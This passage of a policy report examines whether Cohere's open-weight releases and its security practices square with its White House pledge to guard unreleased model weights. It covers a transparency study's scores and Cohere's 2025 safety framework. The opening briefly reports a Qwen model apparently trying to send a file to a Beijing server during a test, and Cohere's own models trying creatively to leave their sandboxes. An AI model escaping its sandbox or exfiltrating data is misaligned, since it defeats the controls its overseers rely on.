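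*ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Sizov, 2026) reported that critics made much the same objection, and that outside researchers thought a messy training environment was a more likely explanation than espionage. Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that Cohere's own models also got "very creative" in trying to leave their sandboxes. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reported that Alibaba was not immediately available for comment.

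Cohere used the episode to argue against the idea that a company's data is safe as long as it runs an open model on its own servers. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* warned about "untrusted" models, which implies that open weights are safe if the customer can trust the developer. Cohere counts itself among the trustworthy developers.

This is sensible advice, but it undercuts part of Cohere's case for Command A+. In May Cohere had advertised "zero hidden backdoors" and "full visibility into model architecture and behavior" among the benefits of its open release. The Qwen weights were also public, but that didn't make the behaviour visible. Nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads code, so testers have to run the model and may miss problems. Cohere's October post also criticised closed models because customers never see where the training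 data came from, but Cohere hasn't published the training data for Command A+ either.

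## Whether the releases and Cohere's safeguards meet the pledge

Cohere did not break the text of its pledge by publishing Command R+ or the Aya models. It committed to protect unreleased weights against releases it didn't choose, and it chose these. Under the White House's summary, companies should also consider security risks before a release, and Cohere has published little to show that it did. There is also little public evidence of how it guards its unreleased weights.

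For each release, one can ask whether the pledge covered the model, whether Cohere meant to release it, and whether Cohere considered the security risks beforehand.

### Whether the models were in scope

The pledge almost certainly covered Command R+. The White House text applies to models "overall more powerful" than the signing company's most advanced one. Cohere's release note, *Command R+ is a scalable LLM for business*, calls the model "our newest and most performant large language model". Bloomberg's *AI Unicorn Cohere Debuts New Business-Friendly Model* (2024) reported that Cohere considered it its most powerful technology yet.

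It makes little difference here whether the threshold stays at Cohere's best model of September 2023 or rises with each launch, because Cohere published the weights at launch and then had nothing left to protect.

Before the launch, Cohere had a duty to protect the Command R+ weights. A leak in March 2024 would have been an unsanctioned release even though Cohere was about to publish the model, because Cohere would have lost the chance to fix a problem or cancel the launch. The duty arguably continues for any version Cohere never published, such as a copy from before the model was trained to refuse requests.

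Aya 101 is a less clear case, but it was probably out of scope, in which case commitment 3 never applied to it. It may well have beaten Cohere's commercial model in some of its 101 languages and lost badly in English, but "overall more powerful" would be a strange description of a small model built on an older one from Google. There was also less to steal, because anyone could already download Google's original.

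### Whether Cohere meant to release them

Cohere clearly intended both releases, so neither was a leak. On the model card for Command R, which is smaller than Command R+, Cohere Labs described its aim as "releasing the weights of a highly performant 35 billion parameter model" to researchers around the world. For Command R+, Cohere Labs runs the download page itself and provides a licence for the weights.

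This satisfies the signed text, which guards only against "unsanctioned" releases. The text also requires Cohere to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", but owners of intellectual property may give it away.

### Whether Cohere considered the security risks

The condition about security risks comes from the fact sheet that announced Cohere's pledge, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House didn't define "security risks" there, but it named biosecurity and cybersecurity as two of the most significant sources of risk that testing before release should guard against. A company that tested only for offensive language would therefore have missed much of what the White House had in mind.

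Most of the tests that Cohere has reported for Command R+ are of that kind. According to the *Command R and Command R+ Model Card*, Cohere evaluated both models on BOLD, a set of nearly 24,000 prompts that test for bias about profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. It found that the models rarely produced toxic text and that Command R+ was slightly less biased than Command R. Cohere reported no tests of whether either model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer.

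Cohere's card gives three examples of misuse: faking public opinion, generating misinformation or other harmful content, and making important decisions about people without human oversight. Cohere warns that it may restrict access to its hosted service if customers do these things, but losing that access would not stop someone who has downloaded the weights.

The card is also poor evidence of what Cohere did before the launch, because the company updated it on 31 October 2024, almost seven months after releasing Command R+. The card that accompanies the Command R download has no safety test results. In it, Cohere Labs says it trained the model to match human preferences for "helpfulness and safety". The card's sample prompts also begin with a "safety preamble" that tells the model not to answer harmful or immoral questions, but anyone running the model can delete it.

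None of this proves that Cohere ignored severe risks. It may have run tests and kept the results private, or it may have reasoned that Command R+ was no more capable than models people could already use. Either would arguably count as considering the risks. The condition is hard to check from outside because a company can meet it through internal discussions that it never discloses.

Cohere is more open to criticism under the commitments on testing and reporting. Commitment 1 requires testing for biological, chemical and cyber risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Cohere could argue that these risks weren't relevant to a model for summarising company documents. That argument is reasonable for a hosted business product but weaker for open weights, which anyone can retrain for any purpose.

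The public report under commitment 6 need only include "the safety evaluations conducted", so a company that never tested for dangerous capabilities would have no such results to report. If Cohere fell short with Command R+, it was probably by testing too little under commitment 1, not by publishing the weights.

### The case that the releases were inconsistent

A critic could argue that this reading misses the point of the pledge. The White House wanted companies to protect weights because the wrong people could do damage with powerful models. Cohere promised to protect its best model from hackers and disloyal employees, then offered that model, Command R+, to anyone who filled in a form. Even a foreign intelligence service could now get the weights without stealing them. On this view, protecting weights before release makes little sense if the same people can download them afterward.

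The counterargument is that the White House left the decision to publish with the developer. Meta and Stability AI, both known for publishing weights, accepted the same commitment. If the White House had wanted them to stop, it would surely have said so in writing. The fact sheet's phrase "released only when intended" also implies that companies will sometimes intend to release. Protecting weights before a decision to publish still gives the company time to find out whether publishing would be dangerous.

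Another argument relies on the word "proprietary" in the title of commitment 3. Cohere kept its rights in Command R+ and charged businesses to use it, so the weights were still proprietary after the release. If the title covers all proprietary weights, Cohere had a duty to protect them and instead put them online.

Such a duty would be impossible to carry out. It would also be easier to satisfy with fewer restrictions on use, which is perverse for a security rule. Cohere could reduce or escape the breach by giving up more of its rights, for example by switching Command R+ to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which would make the weights less proprietary but no safer.

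The more persuasive objection is that, although the pledge lets developers decide to publish weights, its purpose implies that they should first know something about the danger. If Cohere published its strongest model without checking whether it could help with biological or cyber attacks, it kept to the signed text but not to the spirit of the White House's summary. Whether Cohere checked is unknown. It could answer much of this objection by publishing a short account of what it considered before each release.

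### How Wang and colleagues scored Cohere

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using evidence the companies had published by 31 December 2024 and excluding press reports and leaks. Cohere met 13 of the 30 indicators, or 43%, compared with an average of 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

Cohere automatically received four points for watermarks and similar labels on AI-generated sound and images because its flagship models don't produce either. Without these four indicators it would have scored 9 of 26, or 35%, although about half of the companies benefited from the same rule. Wang and colleagues denied Cohere the point for reporting safety evaluations because its published tests covered bias and toxicity but not severe risks.

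On weight security Cohere scored zero out of three:

- **Cybersecurity for weights.** Cohere cited SOC 2, a general standard for auditing a company's security controls, but gave no details specific to model weights.
- **Insider threat detection.** Wang and colleagues found no relevant evidence.
- **Limits on access.** Cohere restricted cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools to "authorized employees who require it for their role". Wang and colleagues decided that this wasn't the same as restricting access to weights.

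The last of these zeros is debatable. Weights are usually stored on cloud infrastructure, so limiting access to the infrastructure also limits access to the weights, if only roughly. Google received the corresponding point for similar-sounding access controls, which admit only necessary personnel for business purposes. The zero for insider threats is easier to defend, and Anthropic was the only model developer to earn that point.

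Wang and colleagues gave Cohere zero for weight security, but they reported two averages for the sixteen companies, 17% and 23%, because they scored Palantir inconsistently. In the tables, they gave Palantir full marks by default because, as far as they knew, it didn't develop frontier models, which makes the average 22.9%. In the abstract and introduction, they listed Palantir among eleven companies with zero, which lowers the average to 16.7%. In the results section, they mixed the two, reporting the 22.9% average but also stating that eleven companies scored zero and none received full marks.

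### What the zero means

A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues didn't find enough public evidence, not that Cohere left its weights unprotected. The companies never promised to publish their security arrangements, but Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each indicator, so some disclosure is possible.

The choice of model is another problem. Wang and colleagues used Command R+ as Cohere's flagship, but its weights had been public for almost nine months by the cut-off, so Cohere could no longer keep them secret. It would have been more useful to ask how Cohere guarded its next flagship, Command A, which it released in March 2025 and was presumably already developing.

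The study therefore doesn't show whether the releases were consistent with the pledge. Cohere lost its points for a lack of disclosure, not for publishing Command R+. The study also couldn't have revealed a theft, since it used only what companies chose to publish about themselves.

A higher score wouldn't have proved much either. In 2024 Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* examined the companies that signed in July 2023, a group that doesn't include Cohere. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, thought most of these companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. The bug bounty commitment, for example, was so vague that a company could arguably meet it with a programme that excluded many problems with its models.

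### Cohere's 2025 safety framework

Six weeks after the study's cut-off, Cohere published its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework. Cohere (2025) presented it as part of several industry commitments, including those it had made in Seoul. The framework is the company's fullest public account of its security and would probably have improved Cohere's score in the study.

Cohere lists multifactor authentication, access based on an employee's role, and "just-in-time" access, which grants permission only when someone needs it. It adds that "internal access to unreleased model weights is even more strenuously restricted". These access controls are close to what Wang and colleagues were looking for, although Cohere doesn't explain who gets access or who approves it. Cohere also says it monitors its networks and devices. It names insider threats among the dangers its controls address, but doesn't describe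 a dedicated programme for detecting them.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, compares twelve companies' policies. METR credits Cohere with measures for weight security, but Cohere's policy has only four of the nine elements METR looked for, the fewest of the twelve. The policy sets no conditions for halting a release and no capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that would trigger stronger protection.

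Cohere instead uses what it calls a "bright line". It considers a model safe to launch if tests show "no significant regressions compared to our previously launched model versions". The chief executive has delegated the final decision to the chief scientist.

Comparing a new model with the previous one is a sensible way to stop a product from getting worse, but a poor test for new dangers, because it covers only what Cohere measured on the previous model. For example, a new model could be much better at writing malware and still pass if its bias scores haven't fallen, its coding scores have risen, and Cohere doesn't measure help with malware.

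Cohere assesses malware as one of its potential harms and rates the likelihood as low "in enterprise contexts", because businesses usually control how their staff use software. It acknowledges that the same models would pose different risks in, for example, a consumer chatbot. By that reasoning, public weights need a separate assessment, since someone who downloads them may have no employer controlling their use and no account that Cohere can close. The framework contains no such assessment and no rule about when Cohere may publish weights.

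Cohere also says it doesn't use thresholds for catastrophic risks because research on them is immature, and because studies of biological risk often overlook the steps an attacker needs beyond getting information. It put this more bluntly in the announcement: "We are not focused on speculative risks". One could count this as having considered security risks and found the evidence weak. That would be a fair defence of later releases, at least until the evidence changes. It is a weaker defence of Command R+, which Cohere published ten months before giving this explanation.

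Cohere called the framework a first version and promised updates, but version 1.0 still appears to be the latest, and it predates the release of Command A+.

In May 2026, Cohere obtained FedRAMP High authorisation, which lets US federal agencies use its models through Second Front's approved platform (Second Front, 2026). Cohere has also appointed Jaya Baloo as its first chief information security officer. Both are good signs for its general security, but neither shows who can copy an unreleased model.

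### Weights on customers' machines

Cohere lets customers install its models on their own servers, which creates a risk that a purely hosted service wouldn't have. If the customer is a bank, Cohere delivers the model in a container, a package with the software needed to run it. Cohere says it then has no access to the bank's computing environment, so it probably wouldn't notice if an administrator at the bank copied the weights to a portable drive.

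If weights installed on a customer's servers count as unreleased and the pledge covers the model, the pledge is difficult to apply. Cohere can restrict access among its own employees, but a customer such as a bank decides which of its staff can reach the server. Cohere's system for detecting insider threats presumably covers only its own network. Each installation also gives attackers another copy to target.

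Cohere's framework describes nothing that would stop an authorised administrator from copying the model. Its published safeguards mostly address other dangers. Cohere fixes security flaws in the containers and has an outside firm try to break into them before significant releases, which makes it harder for outsiders to get in. It also tells private customers that they are responsible for monitoring how people use the model. Contracts may forbid administrators from copying the model, and banks tend to take both contracts and security seriously.

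In September 2026 Cohere strengthened the protection of Model Vault, a hosted service that gives each customer a separate system. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported that the service uses confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while the model processes it. Cohere offers this to hide customers' data from itself and from cloud providers. Similar technology could in principle hide weights from a customer's administrators, but Cohere did not announce that use.

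Publishing weights reduces this exposure because people can legally download a model such as Command A+ instead of stealing it from a customer such as a bank. The risk is greatest for models that Cohere installs privately and doesn't publish, such as its search models, but the pledge probably doesn't cover these because they aren't "overall more powerful" than Cohere's flagship. The pledge would matter most if Cohere delivered a stronger flagship to customers without publishing its weights.
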